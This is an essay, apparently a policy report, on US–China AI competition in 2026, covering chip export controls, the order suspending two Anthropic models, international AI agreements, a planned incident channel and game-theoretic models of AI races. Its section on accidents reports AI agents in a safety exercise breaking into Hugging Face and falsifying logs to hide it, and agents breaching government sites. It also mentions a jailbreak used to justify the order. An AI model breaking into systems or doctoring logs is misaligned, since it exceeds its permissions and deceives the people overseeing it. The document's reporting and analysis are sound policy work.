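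The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers likely routes for smuggling. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. Hausenloy and his co-authors suggested Singapore as a site for MAGIC, their proposed world laboratory. An international body equipping a laboratory there today would need permission from one of its members to buy the chips.

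American officials are divided over how tightly to restrict China's access to AI chips. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that the Commerce Department pointedly said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that four agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but that Commerce did not. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. Trump said one camp "wants to be friendly with China" and the other wants "a blowup", and called both views acceptable.

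### The order against two models

Until June 2026, American controls in practice covered the chips and tools behind AI but not access to the models, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which it had released days earlier. The requirement included foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The two releases share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for public use.

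The US directive that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the directive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

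The government seems to have been worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said officials had shown it only a narrow one, which consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and the company said other public models could find them too. It argued that if every company had to recall models over flaws this small, nearly all new releases would stop. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but the government published no detailed evidence that outsiders could use to check its claims.

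The dispute ended quickly. On 26 June the government let a select group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. The dispute also affected OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved and said that this kind of oversight should not become the long-term default.

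The United States may have imposed the order to keep a strategic asset for itself. Or it may have been trying to stop criminals and hostile states from misusing a model with weak safeguards, and chose an export control because it had no better legal tool. The second explanation fits the ending better, since the government lifted the order for foreigners once it was satisfied about safeguards. But the partial easing on 26 June favoured American users, and the original order applied equally to a British hospital, a Canadian engineer and a Chinese intelligence officer, which fits the first explanation better.

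The legal method a government uses to protect AI affects international research more than its motive does. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. If the government ordered such controls on a joint laboratory's best model, many of the scientists would need individual permission to do their jobs. The controls could also exclude the foreign talent that NSM-25 called a national security priority.

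The order may not have protected the asset effectively, either. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to track, such as a chip with a serial number. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that others complained the shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. In November, BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights, which it had never enforced. The US government therefore has much more detailed rules for renting chips than for the models that run on them.

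### The argument over slowing down

The race with China became the central issue when some companies asked for a slower pace. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, companies coordinate how fast they advance, and governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

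Trump rejected the idea within two days, saying that a smart president was enough to keep AI in check. Rendall and colleagues quote him as adding that "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." He did not address Amodei's main concern, since a country can be ahead of China and still lose control of the AI it builds. He did identify a real disadvantage of slowing down alone, though how large it is depends on how Chinese companies make progress.

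Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones on average. By a rough calculation, if American companies stopped for three months and Chinese companies carried on at full speed, the pause would use up more than 40% of the American lead. But Chinese developers may depend partly on American progress. Dodge and Hochberg think that DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models, despite rules against it. The more Chinese companies learn this way, the more an American pause would slow them down too, and the less of their lead American companies would lose.

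Xi Jinping has not publicly offered to slow down in return. When he met Trump in Shenzhen in November, he called for the two countries to work together on AI's safety risks and to keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. Both goals are compatible with building more powerful models as fast as possible. Each government can therefore cite the other's lack of restraint as a reason to continue.

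### Is it a race?

In a race, each side speeds up because it believes the other is trying to reach the same goal first. The United States and China clearly compete over chips, commercial models and military uses of AI, but it is much less clear that both are racing to build superintelligence. Handing over research would be most dangerous in a race of that kind.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues that people and organisations associated with the United States largely constructed the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who cite his work, also conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". China's official plans offer some support for this view because they set targets for getting businesses and households to use AI, which one would not expect from a government staking everything on a single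 breakthrough. Published plans are limited evidence, though, because a government would probably keep a crash programme secret.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China seeks advantage and would break any agreement. They think Beijing favours international limits for two reasons. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. China is also behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down.

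The second reason is plausible, but it applies to any country that is behind, whether or not it plans to cheat. An honest China that feared losing control of AI would also propose international limits. Beijing's proposals are therefore little evidence of whether it plans to cheat. The amount of inspection it accepted at its own data centres would be better evidence.

The hawks have direct evidence that China uses AI against other states. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run an espionage campaign in which Anthropic's coding tool did 80 to 90% of the work autonomously. The group attacked about 30 targets and got into roughly four. If Anthropic identified the attackers correctly, a Chinese agency was willing to use an American company's AI for spying while Beijing was asking for global cooperation. But states that sign treaties also spy on each other,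 so this does not show that China would violate an AI agreement, and it has little bearing on superintelligence.

The two sides of this debate are partly arguing about different things. China could be uninterested in a race to superintelligence and still be determined to steal American research and evade rules that hurt it. Dodge and Hochberg describe a country that uses American models to train cheaper ones and then gives them away, which undercuts American companies' profits. That is a good strategy for a country that is behind, but it would be an odd one for a government convinced that whoever built superintelligence first would rule the world, because free weights help every other country as well.

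American behaviour doesn't fit a strict race either, because a government that expected a small lead in AI to be decisive would not sell powerful chips to its rival for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. In November 2026 he suggested that sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years, once they were no longer the best available, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a compilation of Singapore press reports.

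The sales may also have a more strategic explanation. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly argued that selling more chips to China benefits the United States, and some officials may agree. But the same administration restricted the renting of those chips abroad. Most likely, officials disagree and Trump has not settled the argument. That is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about a determined race, but it makes American promises harder for other states to rely on.

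Many people who talk about an AI race would gain from the policies they use it to justify. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta builds AI models, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", according to Rendall and colleagues. Nvidia also cited the need to stay ahead of China, but to oppose limits on its chip sales abroad. When the Biden administration announced the Diffusion Rule, Nvidia said the rule risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage", as Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports.

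When several large companies say that countries are racing, their agreement adds little evidence, because they have a commercial motive for saying so. The claim may still be true, and advocates of restraint have interests too. A company near the front, for example, might welcome a coordinated slowdown that stopped others from overtaking it. Government spending, military programmes and the way each country uses its scarce chips would be better evidence of a race.

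The evidence suggests that the United States and China are in serious competition. The American government often talks about a race, but neither government clearly behaves as though superintelligence were the only goal. This conclusion is less certain for China, because American export controls have limited its choices. A government that wanted superintelligence but lacked the chips might also promote cheap models, encourage widespread adoption and call for international cooperation. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies trained their latest models on Blackwell chips that the United States bars from export to China. If he is right, the chip shortage is less severe than it looks, and China's apparent lack of interest in a race is somewhat better evidence of its real intentions. But Chinese companies would also have already found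 ways around the controls, as Dodge and Hochberg would expect.

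## Which international AI agreements have states joined, and what have they kept out?

No government has yet handed its frontier AI research to an international body, but most have joined at least one international agreement on AI. The binding agreements exclude defence and much of national security. Only non-binding agreements cover military AI. The United States and China have also opened their own dialogue, which consists mainly of a planned channel for warning each other about accidents and an unwritten understanding about human involvement in military decisions.

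| Instrument | Who takes part | What they must do | Military and security uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | The 27 EU states | Enforce binding rules on AI sold or used in the EU | Exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan | After ratifying, make sure AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National defence is outside the treaty, and parties may exempt national security work |
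| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | Nothing binding | Covers only the "non-military domain" |
| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Nine founding states and the EU | Nothing binding; members compare and improve tests | Members choose what to share |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña (2026) | 35 of the 85 states present | Nothing binding; 20 principles | Covers military AI, but members share information only where national security allows |
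| UN resolution on autonomous weapons (2025) | 164 states for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Nothing binding; more talks | Covers weapons directly |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China's proposal of July 2025 | Cooperate on development, standards and governance | The plan published with it deals with civilian AI |

### Binding rules and their exemptions

The EU AI Act is the strictest of these instruments, because companies that break it can face large fines. Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the exemption applies to private contractors as well as ministries. A company that sells a dual-use product, such as the same image-recognition system for an army and for hospitals, still has to follow the act for the hospitals.

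Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market. The act therefore regulates products more than research, and an EU state could comply fully while running a military AI laboratory without any foreign inspection.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join. Article 3 excludes national defence from the treaty. It also lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still comply with international law and respect the country's democratic institutions. For private companies, a party may either apply the treaty's rules or take other suitable measures. The convention also exempts most research on systems not yet available for use.

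The defence exemptions in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention are limited evidence that governments think AI is militarily useful. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, and the Council of Europe's statute has kept national defence out of its work since 1949, so governments would probably have left defence out of both texts anyway. The convention's national security exemption is better evidence, because the statute did not require it and governments had to negotiate it.

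The UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created by consensus in August 2025, have no military role. The panel writes a yearly summary of scientific research without recommending policies, and the Dialogue brings governments together to talk. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. If military relevance were the main obstacle to agreement, the United States should have found it easy to accept a panel that cannot inspect a laboratory or ask for secret information. Its vote looks more like opposition to the UN having a role in AI than protection of a military programme.

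The network of AI safety institutes suggests that what governments will share depends on their partners as well as the subject. The United States helped found the network in 2024 with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China was not among the founders. Members test models together and compare their methods, which comes closer to sharing frontier research than anything the UN panel does. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

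### Voluntary rules for military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The United States and China endorsed the call to action from that year's meeting in The Hague. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states including the United States endorsed a longer "blueprint for action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states present signed the declaration, and the United States and China declined.

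The principles in the A Coruña text were modest. Its signatories affirmed that humans are responsible for weapons that use AI, and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. They included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, so two nuclear powers and a state at war found the principles compatible with their security.

The same month, the United States and China both endorsed the declaration of a civilian summit in New Delhi, which was also voluntary but concerned spreading AI's economic and social benefits. The two governments thus accepted a weak civilian text and refused a weak military one within a few weeks. This fits the claim that states accept less as military relevance rises, although the two texts also differed in other ways.

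The UN votes on autonomous weapons show how quickly a government's position can change. The General Assembly passed resolutions calling for more work on these weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. None of them banned the weapons. The United States voted for the first two resolutions, but in December 2025 it voted against the third, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi. China abstained. Detailed talks take place under a separate UN weapons convention whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block a treaty.

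Biden's administration endorsed the REAIM texts and voted for the resolutions on weapons, while Trump's rejected both and opposed the civilian UN panel. AI became more useful to armed forces over the same years, so it is unclear from these votes how much of the change in the American position came from military interest and how much from Trump's dislike of international rules. China's record is harder to explain by a change of leader, since Xi was in power throughout.

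China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization covers only civilian matters. Premier Li Qiang suggested Shanghai as its seat, and the plan he presented with the proposal deals with industry, data, energy, standards and safety. Xi asked for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Such an organisation could help poorer countries obtain AI and help Chinese companies sell it to them, and China could lead the organisation without opening its military laboratories to outsiders.

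### From Lima to the incident channel

The United States and China made their first joint statement on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of either government. Neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, and neither gave up a weapon or agreed to an inspection. But both put this limit on military AI in writing in their published accounts of the meeting.

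Trump and Xi returned to the subject in 2026, when they met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In May, Bessent said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to write American practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world". On this view, talks let the leading country set the terms while it still can, which gives China a reason to be wary of them.

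Officials discussed a channel for AI concerns when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Four days later, Xi told Trump at the White House that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" in AI. He proposed exchanging views on its risks and benefits and working together to prevent its misuse, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

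Xi's offer was broader than what the two sides agreed. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement, only an American plan for an incident line. On 26 September the two governments announced that they would set up the channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

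China accepted the dialogue but described it differently. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called it an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence and said the UN should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Trump administration, which opposes that role for the UN, can treat the dialogue as a substitute for global rules, while China can treat it as a step towards them. They don't need to settle that disagreement as long as they discuss only accidents.

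Bessent described the American aims in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. Besides the exchange on testing, he expected the two sides to share good practice for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, but that neither country should have illusions about their differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

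If officials exchange testing methods, they will go a little beyond warning each other about accidents. Sharing a test for dangerous biological knowledge, for example, could help the other country make its own models safer, but it could also reveal which dangerous abilities American testers thought worth looking for. The two governments can share general methods fairly safely, but the detailed questions and results are more sensitive.

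The American and Chinese armed forces talk through a separate channel. Their officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and naval officers from both countries discussed safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The talks are meant to keep encounters between ships or aircraft from turning into fights. They show that military rivals can accept practical rules and regular contact, as long as neither has to reveal how its weapons work.

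### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent described their understanding on military AI to the television channel CNBC. He put it in three different ways, all of which appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026):

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
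- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These are very different commitments. If a commander orders an attack and 500 drones then choose their own targets, the attack satisfies the last version because a human launched the operation. The broadest version would require a person to take part in the decision about each target. The narrow versions would leave both countries free to build and use most of the autonomous weapons their armed forces are likely to want.

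The official Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. The Chinese foreign ministry's version, according to EconoTimes, also includes a call from Trump for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no specific mechanism.

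| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | An AI dialogue between governments and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent | AI stays under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

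Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described but preferred not to announce a limit on his armed forces. Or Bessent may have made a general remark about human control sound more definite than it was. The Chinese text fits both explanations. The Shenzhen understanding covers more military activity than the Lima commitment, but the evidence for it is much weaker, because in Lima both governments published the same commitment.

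*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. He supports the understanding but thinks it needs clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans. Otherwise, officers under the pressure of war could simply approve whatever a machine recommended.

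Trump's remarks favored restraint more than his policy did. He said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He rejected "globalist" regulation at the same Pacific summit, but he may not have seen a contradiction, since each president can decide for himself what a promise between them means, whereas an international body could decide for them.

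Bessent likewise told CNBC that the understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". He said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against Chinese models used in cyber attacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the administration had tightened its controls on renting AI chips to Chinese companies.

Trump and Xi also issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The three leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no date and announced no arms control talks. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) also lists points on UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials, but none on AI. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

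Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they publish a text there that says the same thing in both languages and defines a "major" operation, the Shenzhen understanding will be much stronger evidence that the two countries can limit military AI. Repeating the promise to keep AI under human control would add little to that evidence.

### Why accidents led to warnings but not shared research

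Accidents with AI agents, systems that do tasks such as browsing websites or running programs with little supervision, made the talks more urgent. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to an earlier report by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. OpenAI's agents also got into several US government websites, and other laboratories then reported similar episodes, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

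An accident of this kind could be especially dangerous between the United States and China, because the victim may not be able to tell it from an attack. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and shuts down a Shanghai hospital's computers. Chinese investigators see that a skilled attacker broke in from the United States and tried to cover its tracks. They might reasonably suspect an American intelligence agency and retaliate. If the American government quickly explains what happened and helps to stop the agent, both countries avoid a crisis.

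The sender of such a warning can describe the agent's behaviour, the computers it used and how to block it without revealing the model weights or the training method. Both governments benefit if the damage stops, and neither gains a noticeable advantage over the other. The same is true of some other subjects Bessent has suggested for the dialogue, such as keeping cyber and biological weapons from terrorists.

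Sharing AI research with China would reduce the American lead, even if it also made both countries safer. If an American laboratory told a Chinese one how to train a more capable agent, the Chinese laboratory could use the method in every agent it built afterwards, including military ones. An accident gives the United States a reason to warn China that an agent is loose, but no new reason to help China build one.

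China has more to gain from sharing, since its models are on average behind American ones. This may partly explain why Xi speaks of drawing on each other's strengths while Bessent speaks of testing and alerts. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, also thinks the balance between the two countries makes cooperation harder, because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. According to VOA, he told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

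Even warnings depend on trust. A government that has been caught spying could claim that one of its companies' agents had escaped, so the victim would want proof. The agent's full logs would be the most convincing proof, but they could reveal what the model can do and how its developer tests it. A warning that leaves out all such details may not convince anyone. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

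A government also has to learn of an accident before it can report one. OpenAI says the attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and that it discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If a similar attack hit a Chinese target, a warning to China a week later might come too late to prevent retaliation. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents to them, then agree on a threshold for telling each other and find technical staff to run the system.

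The channel's usefulness could depend on how serious an incident must be before the governments use it. Triolo suggests that the channel might apply whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. A low threshold would give each side more practice and more warning, but would also expose more of its failures to the other. With a high threshold, officials might first use the channel during a crisis. Both sides still had to settle the details when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Veja.

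## Why would a state refuse an agreement that could leave every state safer?

A state may want an AI agreement to succeed and still refuse to join, because it would be worst off if it kept the agreement while a rival broke it. The United States and China could agree to warn each other about accidents partly because sending a warning carries little of this risk. A state that stops or shares its frontier research risks far more.

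Political scientists studied this difficulty in arms races long before AI. They described three problems that can defeat an agreement even between governments that want peace: the security dilemma, relative gains and the commitment problem. More recently, researchers have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to ask when states would race to build advanced AI or hold back.

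### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis starts from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag only if everyone stays at his post. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. They would all rather have the stag, but each has a reason to stay only if he expects the others to stay. For states, the stag is mutual disarmament and the rabbit is a stock of weapons.

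Unlike the hunters, states also face a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but a British navy big enough to protect Britain's trade could also raid anyone's coast. Before the First World War, Britain saw Germany's new fleet as a weapon of attack but often overlooked that its own fleet could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

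Frontier AI can cause the same problem. Suppose the United States trains a model to find flaws in its own military networks. The model could also find flaws in Chinese networks, and Chinese officials cannot tell how the Americans intend to use it, so they build a similar model. American officials take this as proof that China is hostile because, as Jervis explains, a government that is sure its own weapons are defensive assumes that anyone who objects to them must be planning an attack.

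According to *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the security dilemma eases when defence is easier than attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart because the same model can often do both jobs. Whether AI makes defence easier than attack is unsettled, though James Fearon guesses that AI weapons will eventually favour defenders.

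According to Jervis, the dilemma depends most on how much a state would lose if it were exploited. A hunter who will starve tonight takes the rabbit even if he trusts his friends. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what others do. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic. People disagree in much the same way about whether AI could give a state a decisive advantage. A state that could lose its independence if another cheated even once needs far more assurance before it stops its own research.

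Governments can also fail to notice that restraint is possible. A 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. People who ask only whether the United States or China will reach superintelligence first also leave out the possibility that neither will build it.

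### Relative gains

A state may refuse an agreement, even if it expects everyone to keep it, because a rival would gain more from it. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Joseph Grieco (1988) raised this objection against scholars who thought international institutions could help states cooperate without a world government. He argued that they had misunderstood why the lack of a world government inhibits cooperation. If nobody can protect a state from its partners, it has to consider what they might later do with their gains.

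If a state gains *V* from an agreement and its partner gains *W*, we can write the agreement's value to the state as *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *k* measures how much the state minds falling behind. Suppose a joint laboratory is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China. The United States then values the laboratory at 3 − 2*k*, so it joins if *k* is 0.5, which gives a value of 2, but refuses if *k* is 2, which gives −1, even though the laboratory would make it richer.

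Full sharing of frontier research could benefit China more than the United States, because China is behind and has more to learn. Inspectors could not solve this, since nobody would be cheating. An agreement to freeze AI at its present level would instead preserve the American lead, which China might resent.

The size of *k* depends on the partner. Jervis notes that after Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other built more weapons. This helps to explain why the United States tests models with its allies through the network of safety institutes while withholding chips from China. Allies can therefore pool research much more easily than rivals can, but doing so leaves out the state whose competition matters most.

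### The commitment problem and breakout

Fearon gave the standard account of the commitment problem in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). He asked why rational states fight when a peaceful bargain would leave both better off. One of his answers is that a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. Once it is strong, it gains by breaking the promise, and no court can stop it. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

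Suppose the United States offers China a share in the benefits of superintelligence if China agrees not to compete. If superintelligence then gives the United States a decisive advantage, China will have no way to enforce the agreement. Chinese leaders can foresee this, so they have little reason to accept even a sincere offer.

Leaders also change, and Jervis observes that they cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to a peaceful policy. A foreign negotiator has to ask whether an agreement would survive the next election. American support for voluntary rules on military AI, for example, did not survive an election.

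Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could itself help countries make binding commitments, but states would have to make the most important promises before AGI existed.

Breakout means leaving or violating an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. Pooled research is especially vulnerable to breakout because a state that withdraws from a joint laboratory takes home scientists who know the best training methods, and perhaps a stolen copy of the model weights. By comparison, a state that withdraws from an inspection agreement leaves with roughly the knowledge it already had.

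If MAGIC, the proposed international monopoly, closed every national programme, a member could still recall its scientists and start training a model in data centres that previously ran ordinary business software. If training took three months and the other members needed five months to notice, agree on a response and train their own model, the member that left would be two months ahead. MAGIC's secrecy rules would not prevent this, because a government that had decided to train its own model would hardly prosecute its scientists for helping.

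Even without its country leaving a "CERN for AI", a scientist could learn a method at the joint laboratory and use it in a national one the following week. States might respond by contributing only research that would not put them at a disadvantage if other members used it.

One counterargument is that the members who stay have learned the same things as the one that leaves, so they can restart from the same point. The leaver's advantage then comes mainly from surprise and the number of chips it controls. If the laboratory works in separate compartments, as MAGIC would, a member leaves with less knowledge, but the others also know less when they need to catch up.

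Jervis suggests dividing a large exchange into small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has done its part and loses little if the other has not. A joint laboratory could begin with safety tests and share more valuable methods later. This works less well if a single training run could produce a system that gives its owner a decisive advantage, because the last step would then be too large to take on trust.

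### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Supporters of racing often say they would like to stop, but that someone worse would then build the technology. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong that disputes this reasoning, points out that the reasoning has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a stag hunt, by contrast, racing is the best choice only if the other side races.

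In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a state will race even if it fully trusts its rival to hold back, so an agreement must change the rewards, for example by punishing states that cheat. In a stag hunt, an agreement only has to give each state enough confidence that the other will hold back.

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), is an early mathematical treatment. In its model, competitors choose how much care to take, and taking more care slows them down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Competitive pressure makes a disaster more likely because it leads competitors to skimp on safety, and knowing too much about a rival's progress also makes a disaster more likely. A government that learns its rival is only slightly ahead may take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

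In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when each of the two games applies. They assume that exactly one of two equal countries will build AGI, and that each chooses steady or accelerated development. The country that builds it receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives *B*. A steady country has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. If either accelerates, the extra danger reduces both payoffs by *c*.

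If both countries are steady, each expects half of *A* plus half of *B*. A country that accelerates alone raises its expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but loses *c* to the resulting danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*, and a stag hunt, or coordination game, if it is smaller. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.2, accelerating gains 0.3 × 60 = 18. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 10, but mutual restraint is stable if *c* is 30.

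In this game, a country should always accelerate if its rival does, however great the danger, because the rival has already exposed both countries to all of that danger and slowing down would not reduce it. This assumes that two racing countries are no more dangerous than one, an assumption that Abraham and colleagues say future work could change.

In a longer version of the game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round. If one country accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating from then on. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is probably many rounds away and steady work brings large benefits in the meantime. If AGI is close, a country that cheats may win before the other can punish it. Two governments would therefore find it easier to keep an agreement now than when both think AGI is months away.

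Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, adds dangers that build up along the way, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the beliefs of people who want to race. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage and that states are rational, well informed and put survival first. On those assumptions, they argue, a state that races faces three dangers:

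- Its rivals may attack its data centres or chip factories before the project is finished.
- It may lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army.
- The few people who control the system may use it to take over their own country.

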